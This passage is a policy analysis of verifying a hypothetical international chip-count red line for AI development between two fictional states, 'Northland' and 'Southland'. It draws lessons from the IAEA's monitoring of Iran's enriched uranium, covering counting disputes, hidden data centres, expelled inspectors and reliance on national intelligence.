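In January, Northland can work out that Southland will cross the line in about nine and a half months at its current pace. Northland has time to negotiate, and its leaders can tell nervous colleagues that the line is still months away. Southland knows that it can add almost 300,000 chips without giving Northland its stated reason to attack. Third countries know both the timeline and how many chips Southland can still add.

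None of them can tell from the count what the chips are doing. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 700,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days, so Southland could complete 22 of them between two reports. By April, Southland can train anything that a million chips could have trained in January. Northland feared that capability, but its threat doesn't yet apply because the published count is still more than 200,000 chips below the line.

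The October figure is 17,000 H100-equivalents below the one-million line. If converting different types of chip into H100-equivalents involves an error of 2%, the true figure could be anywhere from 963,000 to just over a million. Southland is adding about 1,300 chips a day, so it would cross the line in about 13 days. If the agency takes two weeks to publish, Southland will have crossed the line before the October figure comes out.

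Southland may not know exactly how close it is to the line either, because private companies own the chips and order them months ahead. A cautious government would stop deliveries well before reaching the line. Northland would do well to state in advance which report it will rely on and how long Southland has to correct an excess.

**Disputed.** Suppose that Southland also has 60,000 uninstalled chips in warehouses. Northland's hawks include them and get a total of 1,043,000. Its prime minister, who doesn't want a war, counts only installed chips and says Southland hasn't crossed the line. Netanyahu and Yadlin had the same kind of argument over converted uranium in 2013. Northland could have avoided its dispute by publishing a counting rule.

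A dispute over hidden chips would be worse. If Northland's spies report a secret site with 50,000 chips, that would put the true total over the line, but other countries can't check the claim. Such a site would draw about 70 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, so satellites might well spot its power supply or heat, but they could not show whether the building contained AI chips or ordinary servers. If the report were wrong, Southland could clear itself within days by letting inspectors in, though it might refuse if it had another secret to protect there.

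Southland expels the inspectors after the October report. By the following July, it will have 1.38 million chips if it keeps building at the same pace, or still 983,000 if deliveries stop. Newspapers may keep printing the 983,000 figure in either case.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes methods that need a suspected country's approval from those that need little or no access to it. Northland now has only satellites, spies and records of chip sales. These might give it a rough upper limit on Southland's total. Southland would know the real figure but could not convince anyone of it.

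Northland also has to decide whether the expulsion is itself a reason to attack. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could be presumed to hide a violation, or could itself be defined as one. An explicit rule like this would make hiding riskier, but it would also commit Northland to a crisis over a refusal that might have an innocent explanation.

### Which effects Iran's record supports

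The Iranian record clearly shows the value of early warning, since a single IAEA report in 2012 was enough to forecast Iran's stock of 20% enriched uranium three months ahead. Iran's conversion of its uranium in 2013 is also fair evidence that a public red line can restrain a country that approaches it.

It is much less certain that the line reassured Iran. Israel may have held back for other reasons, and it had no published line when it attacked in 2025. The hope that an AI developer would be safe if it stayed below a stated limit is therefore mostly conjecture.

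Iran's use of the safe zone is well documented. It kept adding centrifuges while its stock of 20% enriched uranium stayed under 250 kg. Southland's safe zone would probably be more valuable, because its researchers could improve their algorithms there without adding any chips.

A published figure can also serve as a pretext for an attack. Netanyahu's nine-bomb figure in June 2025 may have made his intelligence claim more believable, but Israel had prepared its attack well beforehand. The record therefore shows Israel using the inspectors' work as a justification for the attack rather than the reason for it. With AI, the temptation to use a figure this way could be greater, because rivals might also want to destroy each other's data centres for commercial reasons.

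Iran has accused inspectors of helping its attackers choose targets, but no public evidence supports this. For AI, the concern depends on the type of site. Baker and colleagues mention in a footnote that the known locations of computing clusters could inform enforcement, but anyone can already find the largest commercial data centres on satellite images. A registry of every cluster of more than 16 chips would give a rival the addresses of small military sites that it might otherwise never have found.

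The loss of inspections is the best-documented danger, because Iran cut back monitoring after the 2022 censure and again after the 2025 attacks. AI developers and their governments would probably react the same way, although no case has tested this.

### Would states trust the figure at all?

Governments might ignore the agency and rely on their own intelligence services. A state prepared to bomb a rival is unlikely to trust an international official's judgment on whether an attack is necessary. Scher and colleagues expect this, and their draft has the United States and China each run a separate verification effort. By 2025, Netanyahu too was relying on intelligence to argue that his case was urgent.

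Harack and colleagues argue that a state can use intelligence to see the broad shape of another's AI activity, such as its investment in chips and power plants, but can't reliably find out what the computers are calculating. A government in Northland's position might therefore need inspectors more than Israel did, if it cared about training runs as well as buildings.

Third parties would also be more likely to trust the agency than Northland's spies. Baker and colleagues say a drawback of national intelligence is that third parties find it harder to verify, and Israeli leaders cited the IAEA's figures largely to persuade third parties. If Northland's spies estimated that Southland had more chips than the inspectors reported, Northland's generals would believe the spies, but its allies would ask why the published figure was lower.
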